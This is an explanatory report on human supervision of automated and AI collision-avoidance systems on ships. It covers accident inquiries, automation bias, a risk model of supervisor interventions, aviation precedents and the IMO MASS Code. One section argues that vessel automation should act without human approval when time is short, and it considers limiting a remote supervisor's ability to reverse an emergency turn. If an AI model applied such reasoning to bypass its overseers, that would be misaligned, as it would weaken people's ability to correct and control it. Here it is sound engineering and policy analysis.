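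The New Zealand Defence Force inquiry also found poor planning, haste and weak supervision. The supervisor had not completed the training for this type of thruster, and neither the supervisor nor the captain held the required qualification for the ship. The crew had planned engineering breakdown drills for that morning but did not hold them because the reef was so close.

In both accidents, people noticed the problem early and reacted quickly. A simulator study that measured only the time to their first response would have recorded a good takeover time. But they acted on a wrong explanation of the problem and lost the last minutes when they could still have helped. Measurements of takeover time should therefore include the time needed to check that the controls are working.

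### What mariners think of AI advice

No comparable official investigation covers an accident in which an AI tool misled a ship's officer, so the evidence on newer tools comes mostly from opinion and expert analysis. Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, surveyed people through a Belgian maritime academy and its alumni network. Sixty-six completed the survey, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. They viewed still images of one simple and one crowded encounter, and then saw an AI assistant's recommendation with a short explanation.

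Their trust was cautious. On a five-point scale, they tended to disagree that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable, but were neutral on positive statements about it. Trust was about the same in both encounters and was not clearly linked to age or experience at sea. Most said the assistant had not changed what they intended to do.

Even with that last answer, the survey cannot show whether participants would have rejected bad advice. The assistant's advice was always correct, and most participants had already judged the encounters correctly, so they had little reason to change their minds. People may also overestimate their own independence.

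In their comments, participants worried that officers would stop thinking for themselves and that juniors would never learn to judge traffic. They also pointed out that faulty sensors could produce wrong advice. Bainbridge described the same dangers, but the survey measures how many mariners expect them rather than how often they happen.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Human errors analysis for remotely controlled ships during collision avoidance*, studied ships controlled from shore with some crew still on board. They broke collision avoidance into small tasks, asked experts what could go wrong in each and combined the answers in a risk model. In the model, poor coordination between person and computer while choosing a manoeuvre was a pivotal problem. They also cite earlier work on unclear procedures for passing control between ship and shore. Such procedures could lead to the same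 confusion as on the *McCain*, but with the two stations many miles apart. The results rest on expert judgement, so they are more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting accident rates.

### When the tool and the officer disagree

An AI watchkeeping tool might label another ship as routine while the officer sees that its compass bearing is not changing. In a November 2026 opinion article, *A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill*, Tsipursky proposes using this kind of disagreement as a training exercise.

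Invented but plausible figures show why an officer might learn to side with the tool. Of 100,000 contacts, suppose 1,000 are dangerous. The tool wrongly labels 50 of these as routine, and correctly labels 94,050 of the other 99,000. The officer, checking independently, sees a steady bearing for 90% of the dangerous ships and 2% of the safe ones:

| Contacts labelled routine | Number | Officer sees a steady bearing |
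|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 50 | 45 |
| Safe | 94,050 | 1,881 |

In 1,926 cases, the officer flags a ship as dangerous but the tool rates it as safe. The ship is dangerous in 45 of them. An officer who always accepted the tool's rating in these cases would be right about 98% of the time. Months could pass without a bad result, so the habit would seem justified, but the officer would also dismiss 45 dangerous ships they had already spotted.

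The officer's observation raises the chance of danger from about 1 in 1,900 to 1 in 43, which easily justifies another look. Rule 7 of the COLREGs supports the same conclusion, since officers must assume a risk of collision if there is any doubt. Spending another minute taking bearings adds little risk when ten minutes are available, but an officer with only 30 seconds may have to slow down first and settle the disagreement afterwards.

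The officer's check on the tool must be independent of it. If the tool and the officer's display both rely on the same faulty radar, their agreement is little evidence that either is right.

Tsipursky suggests asking trainees what exactly the tool has indicated, which observations would confirm or contradict it, what remains unknown, and when to call the master. The article gives no results from trying this exercise.

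### Crews without automation also miss targets

Defenders of automation can reply that people were missing ships long before they had software to rely on. The *Kiveli*'s poor lookout is one example. On the *Alnic MC*, the crew had to select radar targets by hand, and no one selected the destroyer on the radar linked to the ship's recorder. Frizell and Weir have doubts about human monitors, but they acknowledge that tired and distracted people fail in ways that machines do not.

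The reply is a good one, because a tool can make the lookout less careful and still reduce the number of missed vessels. What matters is how often both miss the same vessel. The percentages below are illustrative:

| | Large ship with AIS | Wooden boat without AIS |
|---|---|---|
| Lookout working alone misses | 5% | 10% |
| Tool misses | 2% | 40% |
| Lookout relying on the tool misses, when the tool has missed | 50% | 50% |
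| Both miss | 1% | 20% |

In this example, reliance makes the lookout far worse at finding vessels that the tool has missed. The share of large ships missed still falls from 5% to 1%, because the tool rarely misses them, but the share of wooden boats missed doubles from 10% to 20%. A trial that counted only large ships would show a clear benefit without measuring the harm to small boats. Accident records from ships with AI watchkeeping can help to show the overall effect, provided they include near misses with small boats.

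### Training and design that can help

The most direct evidence that training helps comes from outside shipping. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly. The training reduced over-reliance but did not remove it. This supports the idea behind Tsipursky's exercise, although a small laboratory study cannot show how long the effect would last on a ship.

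Crews may not retain what they learn from such drills. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* refers to a Navy study suggesting that people return to bad habits about six months after a major accident or scare. Crews would therefore need to repeat the drills regularly, including the first step that both naval crews missed: finding out which mode is active and which station has control.

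Some design changes can block a particular error. Requiring people at both stations to confirm a transfer would have stopped one person on the *McCain* from transferring steering control alone. The ship had this safeguard, but it worked only in the mode the captain had chosen not to use. If crews can switch off a safeguard for convenience, they need a good explanation of what they lose by doing so.

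After the collision, the US Navy decided to replace touch-screen throttles with mechanical ones, according to Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision*. The NTSB had found that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely. Two physical levers should make mismatched throttles easier to see and feel, but the decision is not evidence that accidents have fallen.

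Investigators of the *Manawanui* accident could tell from the recorded thruster angles that the ship was on autopilot, and the thrusters were plainly not doing what the officer had ordered. Another possible change is for bridge systems to use the same data to display "autopilot on, command not followed" as soon as someone moves the controls. If the officer had seen and understood this message at the first failed turn, the crew would have had about three minutes to switch off the autopilot and turn away.

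## When automation should act without waiting for a person

Better training and displays can help a supervisor catch more of the automation's failures. But a supervisor can also cause a collision by taking over from automation that was handling an encounter correctly. Supervision makes a vessel safer only if it prevents more collisions than it causes.

### A simple model of supervised risk

The comparison needs three numbers. The values here are illustrative, not measured. An "encounter" means that two vessels will collide if neither acts.

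- **a** is the chance that an encounter ends in a collision when the automation has no supervisor.
- **r** is the chance that a supervisor corrects such a failure in time.
- **f** is the chance that a false intervention causes a collision in an encounter the automation would have handled safely.

With a supervisor, the risk per encounter is:

supervised risk = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f

Let a be the probability that the automation fails to avoid a collision, r the probability that the supervisor corrects such a failure, and f the probability that the supervisor causes a collision the automation would have avoided. The risk of collision is a without a supervisor and a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × f with one, so supervision helps only if a × r is greater than (1 − a) × f.

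Suppose a is 1 in 10,000 and f is 2 in 100,000. In a million encounters, the automation alone would have 100 collisions. The table shows what happens with supervisors of different ability:

| r | Failures not corrected | Collisions caused by false interventions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 20 | 110 |

A supervisor who corrects 70% of the automation's failures halves the risk of collision, but one who corrects only 10% raises it by about a tenth, despite preventing ten collisions.

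A supervisor becomes harder to justify as the automation improves. If a falls to 1 in 100,000 and f stays the same, the automation alone has 10 collisions per million encounters. Adding a supervisor who corrects 70% of failures raises the total to 23, and even one who corrected every failure would leave 20. A weak supervisor is still worth having when the automation is poor. If a is 1 in 1,000, correcting only 10% of failures cuts the total from 1,000 to 920.

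In practice f would probably fall too, because people override a system less often once they trust it. But the same trust can lower r through automation bias. This problem seems to be common. In pooled results from more than 100 experiments in other fields, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone, and the losses came in decision-making tasks.

### Why r falls when time is short

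To correct a failure, the supervisor must notice it, take control before the last effective manoeuvre and choose a manoeuvre that works. Multiplying the chances of these three steps gives r. The percentages below are again illustrative, but the times come from the earlier examples of two cargo ships and a fast ferry meeting a small boat.

| | Cargo ship, ten minutes | Fast ferry, 32 seconds |
|---|---|---|
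| Notices the failure | 90% | 50% |
| Then takes control in time | 98% | 40% |
| Then chooses a manoeuvre that works | 80% | 50% |
| r | About 0.7 | 0.1 |

With the same a and f as before, the supervisor halves the cargo ship's collision risk but slightly raises the ferry's. An alarm that made the ferry's supervisor notice every failure would raise r only to 0.2, at which point the supervisor would neither raise nor lower the risk. Haste may also raise f, since a person with seconds to decide has little chance to check whether the automation is already turning. If f doubled, the ferry would have 130 collisions per million encounters instead of 110.

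More time does not help a supervisor who lacks the necessary information. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* points out that remote operators depend on the vessel's sensors for every decision. An operator whose display uses the same radar as the automation will therefore miss the same boats.

Suppose missed vessels cause 80% of the automation's failures and poor manoeuvres cause the other 20%. A supervisor who corrects 70% of the poor manoeuvres but none of the missed vessels corrects 14% of all failures, so r is 0.14. With the original a and f, this results in 106 collisions per million encounters, slightly more than with no supervisor. A separate camera that let the supervisor correct half of the failures caused by missed vessels would raise r to 0.54 and reduce collisions to 66 per million encounters.

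### Testing whether people intervene only when they should

Most takeover experiments measure how quickly people respond. In 2024, researchers in Norway published a simulator method that also measures whether people should have responded.

Seven deck officers each supervised an 80-metre container ship in eight traffic situations based on real ferry crossings of a Norwegian fjord. When the automation detected a possible conflict, the officer came to the bridge and saw a chart showing the original route and the proposed manoeuvre. The manoeuvre began one to two minutes later unless the officer intervened. The researchers had written the manoeuvres in advance and made some of them dangerous or poor. Independent experts judged which situations called for an intervention, and the method excludes any situation on which the experts disagree.

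The method gives each officer two main scores. Sensitivity is the share of necessary interventions that the officer made in time, and specificity is the share of sound manoeuvres that the officer left alone. Both are needed because an officer who always took over would have perfect sensitivity but zero specificity. One officer intervened in seven of the eight situations, catching all four bad manoeuvres but also overriding three of the four good ones. Another intervened only twice and so missed at least two of the four bad ones.

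The officers did well in simple traffic but worse in complicated traffic. In one situation, a ferry gave way to a cruise ship although the rules required it to hold its course. Five of the seven officers intervened needlessly, and two of these interventions brought the ships dangerously close. Interviews showed that the officers who made them had not realised this and thought they had handled the situation well. Officers who felt they understood the software's reasoning were no more accurate than the others, so a supervisor's confidence is a poor guide to r or f.

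Several of the officers who intervened needlessly agreed with the proposed manoeuvre and only wanted to start it sooner. A button that approves a manoeuvre and starts it at once would prevent these interventions.

Seven officers are too few to give reliable percentages, and the situations were deliberately hard. Intervening was also right in half of the runs, so the officers had good reason to expect trouble, whereas at sea it would rarely be right. Suppose a supervisor catches 70% of failures, overrides only 1% of sound manoeuvres, and causes a collision in one of every 500 such overrides. If the automation's failure rate, a, is 1 in 10,000, a million encounters would include 70 useful interventions and about 10,000 false ones, which would cause 20 collisions. This rate of 20 collisions per million encounters is the value of f used above.

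An error rate of 1% would most likely produce no errors across the 28 simulator runs in which the officers should have left the automation alone. A company could therefore use this method to find a bad display or a supervisor who intervenes too readily, but it would need hundreds of runs to measure an error rate that low.

### Comparing automation with an unaided crew

An automated vessel may be safer with a supervisor than without one and still be more dangerous than an ordinary ship. A separate test has to compare the supervised vessel with one whose crew steers without the automation.

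*Probabilistic Collision and Grounding Analysis*, from IALA, the international organisation for marine aids to navigation, first calculates how many ships would collide if everyone sailed blindly along their usual routes. It then estimates the share of these collision courses on which neither crew acts in time. In well-regulated Japanese traffic, that share is typically 0.5 in 10,000 for head-on encounters and 1.3 in 10,000 for crossings.

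That is 50 collisions per million head-on encounters and 130 per million crossing encounters. The automation in the example, with 100 per million, would have fewer collisions than these crews in crossings but twice as many in head-on encounters. With the supervisor who halves its risk, it would have 50 per million, the same as the crews in head-on encounters and well below their rate in crossings.

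The crews' figures benefit from collisions that the other ship's officer prevented, so a fair test must also put the automated vessel among ships with people at the controls. The comparison also depends on conditions. In a model of the busy crossing between Helsinki and Tallinn, the risk rises from 2.6 in 10,000 for an alert crew in good conditions to about 20 in 10,000 for a tired, distracted crew in a storm at night. Automation that failed 5 times in 10,000 in both situations would be worse than the alert crew and better than the tired one, a difference that an annual average would hide.

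Accident statistics about human error do not settle the comparison. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026) cites a European figure that 54.2% of the marine casualties and incidents investigated between 2015 and 2024 involved at least one human action. Neither this figure nor the higher estimates for collisions mentioned earlier give the chance of a collision per encounter. The paper also describes DNV guidelines that aim for safety comparable to or better than that of crewed vessels, which is the relevant standard.

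The two tests can give different answers. Suppose a is 4 in 10,000 and the supervisor corrects half of the failures. Supervision then cuts collisions from 400 to 220 per million encounters, so it is clearly worthwhile. But the crews in the Japanese figures would have only 130 per million in crossings, so the company should keep a crew in charge and use the software for advice.

### What field data show so far

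Many ships already use AI watchkeeping aids. *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* (The Maritime Executive, September 2026) reports that the shipping company Seaspan expanded its use of Orca AI's system from limited trials to 100 ships. Torsten Pedersen, who was involved in the rollout and now runs ship management for CMA CGM's own fleet, strongly supports the system.

Seaspan's own team collected the results. The team used the system's data to study how ships manoeuvred on arrival and departure, give captains feedback and identify those who performed especially well. According to the article, the company saw "immediate safety improvements". The data also helped it discuss risky patterns with local pilots.

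The article says that real-world test data suggest a lower risk of collision, but it gives no counts of collisions, near misses, encounters or false alarms. The improvement may have come from the feedback rather than from warnings during a voyage. Even full figures could not provide a value for *a*, because the crews were still steering the ships. The results are better evidence that recorded data can help train captains, which is the use Pedersen emphasises.

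The automation on the Japanese container ship *Genbu* can navigate without human intervention in designated waters, according to the Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026). The 135-metre ship entered regular service between Kobe and Tokyo on 30 January 2026. The foundation also reports that the classification society ClassNK certified four vessels in the programme after successful demonstration voyages, and that the transport ministry then certified their navigation systems.

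These voyages show that the ships can complete real routes. A short series of trips would probably succeed even if the automation were several times more dangerous than a crew, because crews rarely have collisions. A regular service can eventually give better evidence about safety if the operators record every encounter and intervention, and what the automation would have done if no one had intervened.

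### Two aviation rules for decisions that take seconds

Aviation has already had to decide who should act when there is no time for discussion. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft by their radio transponders. If it detects a threat, it tells the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), this instruction typically comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point of approach, and pilots should start responding within five seconds.

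An aircraft's onboard collision avoidance system and an air traffic controller may give pilots opposite instructions. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend while its onboard system was instructing it to climb. After that accident and an earlier near-collision over Yaizu, Japan, regulators clarified which instruction pilots must follow, according to SKYbrary, an aviation safety website. The current British rule, the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow the onboard instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an onboard instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the conflict with the other aircraft is over.

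Like a supervisor ashore, the controller may be working from a picture several seconds old and does not directly know what the onboard system has just decided. The rule is a good argument against letting a remote supervisor reverse an emergency turn halfway through, when the vessel may no longer have room for a different manoeuvre.

EUROCONTROL measures the benefit in almost the same way as the model above. It compares the risk of collision with and without the system, counting both the collisions the system fails to prevent and those it causes. In theoretical calculations, the decision logic of the current standard version cuts the risk to 4.9% of its level without the system. The equivalent figures for the supervisors in the earlier example are 50% and 110%.

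But the system depends on a person to carry out its instructions. EUROCONTROL checked radar recordings and found that pilots were correctly following only 55% of initial instructions eight seconds after they appeared. Other responses were too weak, too strong or in the wrong direction. On many newer Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can therefore fly the manoeuvre while the pilots monitor it.

Some American fighters go further and act without the pilot. Their automatic ground collision avoidance system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. It first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control. In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes a student who passed out during a hard turn and was less than four seconds from death when the system recovered the aircraft.

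The designers of Auto GCAS, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, gave it three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. It acts only when a crash is otherwise almost certain, which keeps false interventions rare. Tests recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, though the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 560 at the 95% confidence level. *Auto GCAS*, a page from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014.

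The Air Force had earlier halted the programme because of a misleading analysis of accident data. Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician who reviewed the programme in 2003, found that the analysis did not account for flying hours. When he included them, he showed that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated. Reports on AI watchkeeping that leave out the number of encounters have the same weakness.

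Both aviation systems have an easier task than a ship's software. The ground does not move, and two airliners can avoid each other by changing height. Their systems also exchange messages, so that one climbs while the other descends. Ships coordinate by following the COLREGs, but their officers may disagree about which rule applies. A needless turn in a crowded strait could also put a ship in front of another vessel, while a needless climb usually takes an airliner only a few hundred feet off its path.

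### Criteria for acting without approval

The model and the aviation examples suggest four conditions under which a vessel's automation should act without waiting for a person:

- **Too little time for a person.** The slowest likely response would take longer than the automation can safely wait, so the vessel fails the timing rule.
- **Measured reliability in the conditions met.** In similar traffic, weather and light, the automation has fewer collisions than a crew would, and fewer than it would have with a supervisor. A good record in open water by day is little evidence about small boats in a harbour at night.
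- **Independent sensing.** A second kind of sensor, such as a thermal camera alongside the radar, can detect vessels that the first misses and help to reject false echoes.
- **A safe fallback.** The ship can still reach a suitable fallback state if the manoeuvre goes wrong or the automation loses track of a vessel.

Time and reliability together decide who should act first:

| | Automation reliable in these conditions | Reliability poor or unknown |
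|---|---|---|
| **A person has enough time** | Automation may act early, and the person can override it | The person decides, with advice from the software |
| **A person has too little time** | Automation acts at once and informs the person | The vessel slows down beforehand or stays out of these conditions |

The last cell matters most for fast boats. Having too little time for a supervisor to step in is a good reason not to rely on one, but it doesn't make the automation reliable. If a company cannot show that either the supervisor or the automation could prevent a collision at a given speed, it should not run the boat that fast.

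When the automation is reliable, asking for approval can increase the risk of a collision. If the fast ferry's software waits 20 seconds for an answer, only 12 of the 32 seconds are left, and a manoeuvre that was safe at the start may no longer be enough. The software could instead slow the ferry at once. Slowing down for a false echo usually does little harm, so slowing down requires less certainty than a sharp turn does.

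The person should normally still be able to override the automation, because it may have missed something plainly visible. In the last seconds, a useful compromise might be to let a remote supervisor slow the vessel further but not reverse its turn. There is a stronger case for giving full control to someone on the bridge, who can see the other vessel directly. Pilots can similarly disregard an instruction that would endanger their aircraft.

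### The difficulty of measuring rare failures

Measured reliability is the strictest of these criteria, because serious failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a is below 1 in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 encounters without a collision. A ship that had ten encounters a day would take about eight years to reach that number, and a major software update in that time could make the earlier results irrelevant. Showing that f is below 2 in 100,000 would take about 150,000 encounters.

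Makers of automated cars face the same problem. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) cites a calculation that a car would have to drive 725,000 miles without a crash or human help to show with 99% confidence that it crashes less often than human drivers. For fatal crashes alone, the distance is 300 million miles.

Records of real traffic contain few useful tests. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025) searched a month of data from US coastal waters and found 49 critical situations in which vessels came close and their paths crossed. Its simulated vessels had no collisions in these situations, but with so few cases the true collision rate could be as high as 6%.

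Simulation can supply the missing failure rates. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) counts collisions and near misses over 100,000 random encounters, and checks how evenly the other vessels are spread around the vessel under test. A run of that size with no collisions would put the failure rate below 3 in 100,000, but only for the dangers that the simulator includes. For example, if the simulated radar never misses a wooden boat, the result does not cover missed detections, the failures that worry supervisors most.

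Supervision also makes the automation harder to evaluate, because when a person takes over, nobody sees whether the automation would have avoided the collision. Operators can partly solve this by replaying each intervention in a simulator without the override. They can also run the software on crewed ships without connecting it to the controls, and compare its choices with the crew's.

This difficulty is a strong argument against removing people from a vessel on the basis of a few good voyages, but a weaker one for adding a supervisor to a fast boat, because r and f are as hard to measure as a.

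### Staying predictable to other crews

When automation acts alone, its actions must also make sense to the people on other ships. A fighter's ground collision system can wait until the last moment because the ground will not react. If a give-way ship's software waited that long, the officer on the stand-on ship would reasonably conclude that it was not going to act, and might manoeuvre as Rule 17 allows. Both ships could then turn at the same time and, with no messages exchanged to coordinate them, turn into each other's path.

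A ship's software needs to follow Rule 8 in normal encounters and keep last-second action for emergencies. Waiting for a supervisor's approval can also make a ship less predictable, because an officer on another ship sees only that it should have turned and has not.

Other crews do not always follow the rules either, as the ferry in the Norwegian test showed, so developers should test a system among vessels steered by people, including some who bend the rules. If every vessel in a test runs the same software, each will tend to move as the others predict, and the collision rate may be much lower than it would be at sea.

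## What the law requires of human oversight at sea

The law may require a person who can overrule the automation, even where the automation would avoid more collisions by acting alone. The most detailed international rules on this are in the MASS Code, which IMO adopted in May 2026 and which took effect on 1 July 2026. The code is voluntary, so its oversight duties bind a ship only if a government chooses to enforce them. This is usually the government of the flag state, the country where the owner registered the ship.

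### Which ships the Code covers, and when it may become binding

The Code covers cargo ships under chapter I of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety. In practice, these are ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) gives the same minimum size.

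However automated a ship is, it comes under the Code only if the technology takes over or adds to work the crew would otherwise do, and the flag state decides that the ordinary rules are impracticable or insufficient. The Code then applies to each autonomous or remotely operated function, even on a ship with people on board.

IMO (2026) gave this timetable when it announced the Code:

| Date | Step |
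|---|---|
| December 2026 | Work on a framework for the "experience-building phase", a trial period for the voluntary Code |
| 2028 | Development of the binding Code |
| By 1 July 2030 | Expected adoption of the binding Code |
| 1 January 2032 | Expected entry into force |

The voluntary version would therefore be in use for five and a half years, possibly longer. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, several delegations called the dates for the binding Code unrealistic and suggested that it enter into force in 2036. The working group kept the 2030 target for adoption but accepted that it might have to change. The group also ran out of time to discuss the framework for the trial period.

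### What people must be able to do

Under the Code, the crew and remote operators responsible for a ship should be able to understand the information from its systems, supervise those systems, check the systems' decisions where appropriate, and intervene or override them if required. They should also "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions without putting the task at risk.

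The override for the navigation system should be simple, take effect immediately and be independent of the system it controls. A stop button that worked through the navigation software would be useless if that software froze.

Every ship should have a human master, who is responsible for its safe operation at all times. The master may work from a remote operations centre only if nobody is on board. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment. Each new master should have enough time to understand the situation before taking command.

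Only one place should be able to control the ship at a time, and displays on the ship and in the centre ashore should clearly show which one has control. On the *John S. McCain*, the crew lost track of which station controlled the steering. The Code does not cover warships, but a cargo ship's crew and the operators ashore could make the same mistake.

The Code sets no limit on how many ships one person may supervise, but each ship needs its own document setting out the minimum staff needed to operate it. A centre with several ships also needs a watchkeeping plan approved by every flag state that issued one of these documents. If a centre adds a second ship, the flag state may have to review the assumptions behind its original approval. Operators should be able to pass one ship's alerts to another desk, which would help when two ships raise alerts at once.

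### Can a function be autonomous and under human control?

The Code defines equipment as "autonomous" if it can determine control actions "without human intervention" under specified conditions. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, argues that this definition seems to contradict the general duty of human oversight. Friedman doubts that any function can be completely autonomous in practice if people must always be able to step in.

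Friedman used a late draft of the Code, and the adopted version weakens part of the argument. Friedman cites a requirement for minimum staffing on board, but the adopted Code lets remote operators fill some or all of the required roles. Friedman also asks whether a remote centre could run without people. The adopted Code defines a remote operator as "a qualified person", so software cannot hold that position.

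The main conflict disappears if "without human intervention" describes how a system chooses its next action and "oversight" describes what people can do if that action is wrong. An ordinary autopilot already moves the rudder on its own, and the officer can switch it off. Collision-avoidance software could similarly begin a turn without approval and still be under human control.

That reading would mean little if the person could not really intervene. Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, warns of a "capability gap", in which someone has responsibility for a ship but lacks the information, time, authority or means to exercise it. Someone who merely receives or confirms the software's decisions is not overseeing them. The person must be able to judge whether the result is reliable in the current conditions, but need not be able to retrace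 every calculation.

This is the better reading, because it gives both provisions a purpose. It also fits the Code's definition of an "agent" as a person or software that may perform or supervise a task. Software can therefore supervise a function from moment to moment, as long as a person is ready to take over. This resembles the on-call arrangement that Rødseth and Wennersberg prefer, and both depend on the person having enough time to respond.

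### Who decides how much time is enough

Because the Code sets no response time, the figure depends on the risk assessment and on the flag state's approval of each ship.

The company first describes the planned operation and its limits, which may include the maximum number of other ships within six nautical miles. It then assesses the risks and shows how people and software will divide the work, in enough detail for the flag state to judge the operators' workload. Next, the company tests the operation. Remote operators should take part in realistic scenarios, and simulations should not replace full-scale trials. The general standard is the safety expected of a conventional ship. If the company later changes the operation, it should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment.

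This flexibility makes sense because no single time limit would suit every ship. A one-minute limit would be needlessly strict for many ocean passages and far too long for a 35-knot boat. But one flag state might approve a three-minute response time after five drills, while another might require hundreds. The binding Code could reduce such differences by specifying how companies must measure response times, without setting the times.

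Approval by the flag state may not be enough either. One country told IMO's committee that it has the right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters.

The committee postponed a Saudi proposal on human-automation interaction until the trial period, which could supply some of the missing evidence. Leite Neves da Luz suggests testing override attempts under time pressure, with poor connections and with competing alerts from several ships. Near misses and failed interventions may be more informative than routine voyages because they show when a person nominally in charge can no longer act.

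### When only seconds remain

An operator cannot meaningfully fulfil a duty to be able to intervene if an encounter leaves less time than they need to understand it. In the earlier example, the 35-knot boat had 32 seconds and its operator needed up to 30. An override button that works instantly would meet the equipment requirement, but the operator would hardly have the "ample time" the Code also calls for.

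An operator who cannot control the last manoeuvre could still control the risk earlier. If the company restricts where the boat may go fast, the operator could confirm that the conditions are met before it speeds up.

A company might also argue that people need to intervene only "if required", and that an override likely to cause a collision is not required. This defence is reasonable for a rare emergency, such as a boat suddenly appearing from behind a moored ship. It is weak if normal operation regularly produces encounters that nobody could handle in time.

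The override provision could also make ships less safe, because a supervisor with only seconds to act may cause more collisions than they prevent. If a company let a remote supervisor slow the vessel but not reverse an emergency turn, it would probably not meet the provision as written, so it would need to convince its flag state that the restriction makes the ship safer.

### Fast craft outside the Code

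Most of the encounters with the shortest deadlines involve craft that the Code does not cover:

| Craft | Why the Code does not apply | Main rules that do |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger ferries | It covers only cargo ships | SOLAS on international voyages, including separate codes for high-speed craft; national law on domestic routes |
| High-speed cargo craft under SOLAS | It excludes them | SOLAS and its codes for high-speed craft |
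| Small uncrewed boats | They are below 500 gross tonnage | National law |
| Naval vessels | It excludes them | National law and the navy's own rules |
| Racing yachts | They are not cargo ships | National law, and racing rules between competitors |

All these craft must also follow the COLREGs when they meet ordinary traffic at sea.

The Code's restriction to cargo ships dates from 2022. IMO's *Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 105), 20-29 April 2022* (2022) records a plan to consider passenger ships later. The resolution adopting the Code invites governments to apply it "as far as practicable" to ships below 500 gross tonnage. A government could therefore apply the Code's oversight duties to a small survey boat, but the Code does not require it to.

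Ships on domestic routes, such as the *Genbu* in Japan and the *Yara Birkeland* in Norway, are also outside the Code's normal scope, whatever their size. National authorities therefore decide how much human oversight these ships need, and much of the early experience with autonomous cargo ships may come from their decisions.

### Keeping a lookout from ashore

Autonomous ships have no special privileges over other traffic. The Code calls for them to comply with the COLREGs. Because the Code is voluntary, it could not relax those binding rules.

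Rule 5 does not specify where the person keeping the lookout must be. The Code accepts that remote operators can keep a safe watch from ashore. Cameras and microphones might therefore satisfy Rule 5 if they give the operator enough information to recognise danger in time. A company would have trouble defending a camera system that could not show a kayak plainly visible from a ship's bridge.

The remote crew must also comply with the STCW Convention, the treaty on seafarers' training and watchkeeping. The officer in charge of a navigational watch must normally be on the bridge or in a directly associated place, such as a chartroom. The MASS Code lets a flag state treat a remote centre as such a place. According to IMO's committee report, one delegation objected that there was too little experience with these centres to decide this. The working group kept the provision, and IMO plans to develop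 mandatory standards for remote crews later.

It is harder to say whether the law allows a bridge with nobody on watch, on board or ashore. The Code allows software to supervise a function, but its watchkeeping provisions mention only crew and remote operators, and they call for "an appropriate and effective watch". The companies studying an unattended bridge on an ore carrier would have to show that detection software, with an officer on call, amounts to a proper lookout at all times. Keeping someone on watch ashore would be legally safer but would reduce the savings.

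Rule 2 also makes ordinary seamanship a legal duty, so owners, masters and crews may have to answer for neglecting a precaution it requires. For a remote crew, such precautions would probably include checking the cameras and data link before entering busy water, slowing down before a known gap in coverage, and calling in more operators when fog is forecast.

Remote crews have little established practice for a court to use as a standard. Leite Neves da Luz points out that how governments apply the Code may shape what they and the industry consider reasonable. A company that ignored the Code could then find it harder to defend its conduct after a collision, even though the Code was voluntary.

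### Who answers for a collision after the link is lost

The Code calls for continuous monitoring of the data link and for the ship to enter a fallback state when necessary. A single failure should not reduce the link's capacity. If a security incident cuts communication, the ship should stay in a suitable fallback state until a secure connection returns.

The master remains responsible throughout, even if ashore and unable to see the traffic or steer the ship. This is an extreme case of the capability gap. But as Leite Neves da Luz explains, the Code covers responsibility for operating the ship and does not determine civil or criminal liability.

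Those questions therefore fall to existing law. In collision cases such as that of the *Kiveli*, courts divide the blame according to each side's fault. A lost link would probably not excuse the ship, nor would it prove that the master was at fault. Much would depend on why the link failed and how well the company had prepared for it. These are plausible outcomes, not settled rules:

| What happened | Who might have to answer |
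|---|---|
| The operator ignored warnings that the link was failing | The operator, the master and the company |
| The ship entered an area with known poor coverage | The company, and the master who approved the voyage plan |
| The link failed and the ship did not enter its fallback state | The company, and possibly the software supplier or shipbuilder |
| The ship stopped as planned, in the path of other traffic | The company, if it should have foreseen the danger |
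| The ship acted properly and another vessel hit it | The other vessel's owner and crew |

More than one party could be at fault, and the remote centre may belong to a different company from the ship. The Code calls for software that investigators can audit and trace to the organisations that developed, supplied or operated it. It also calls for the company to keep, for at least 30 days, records detailed enough to reconstruct automated decisions and remote commands. These records could show when the link failed, what the operator did beforehand and how the ship responded.

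Even with such records, a fishing crew hit by an autonomous ship might struggle to prove whose mistake caused the collision. One country raised the possibility in IMO's committee of strict liability for highly autonomous ships, which would require the owner to pay without proof of fault. This would simplify claims and give owners a reason to invest in reliable links and fallbacks. But unless the rule made an exception, an owner might also have to pay when the other vessel had caused the collision. The preamble of the adopted Code does not mention liability.

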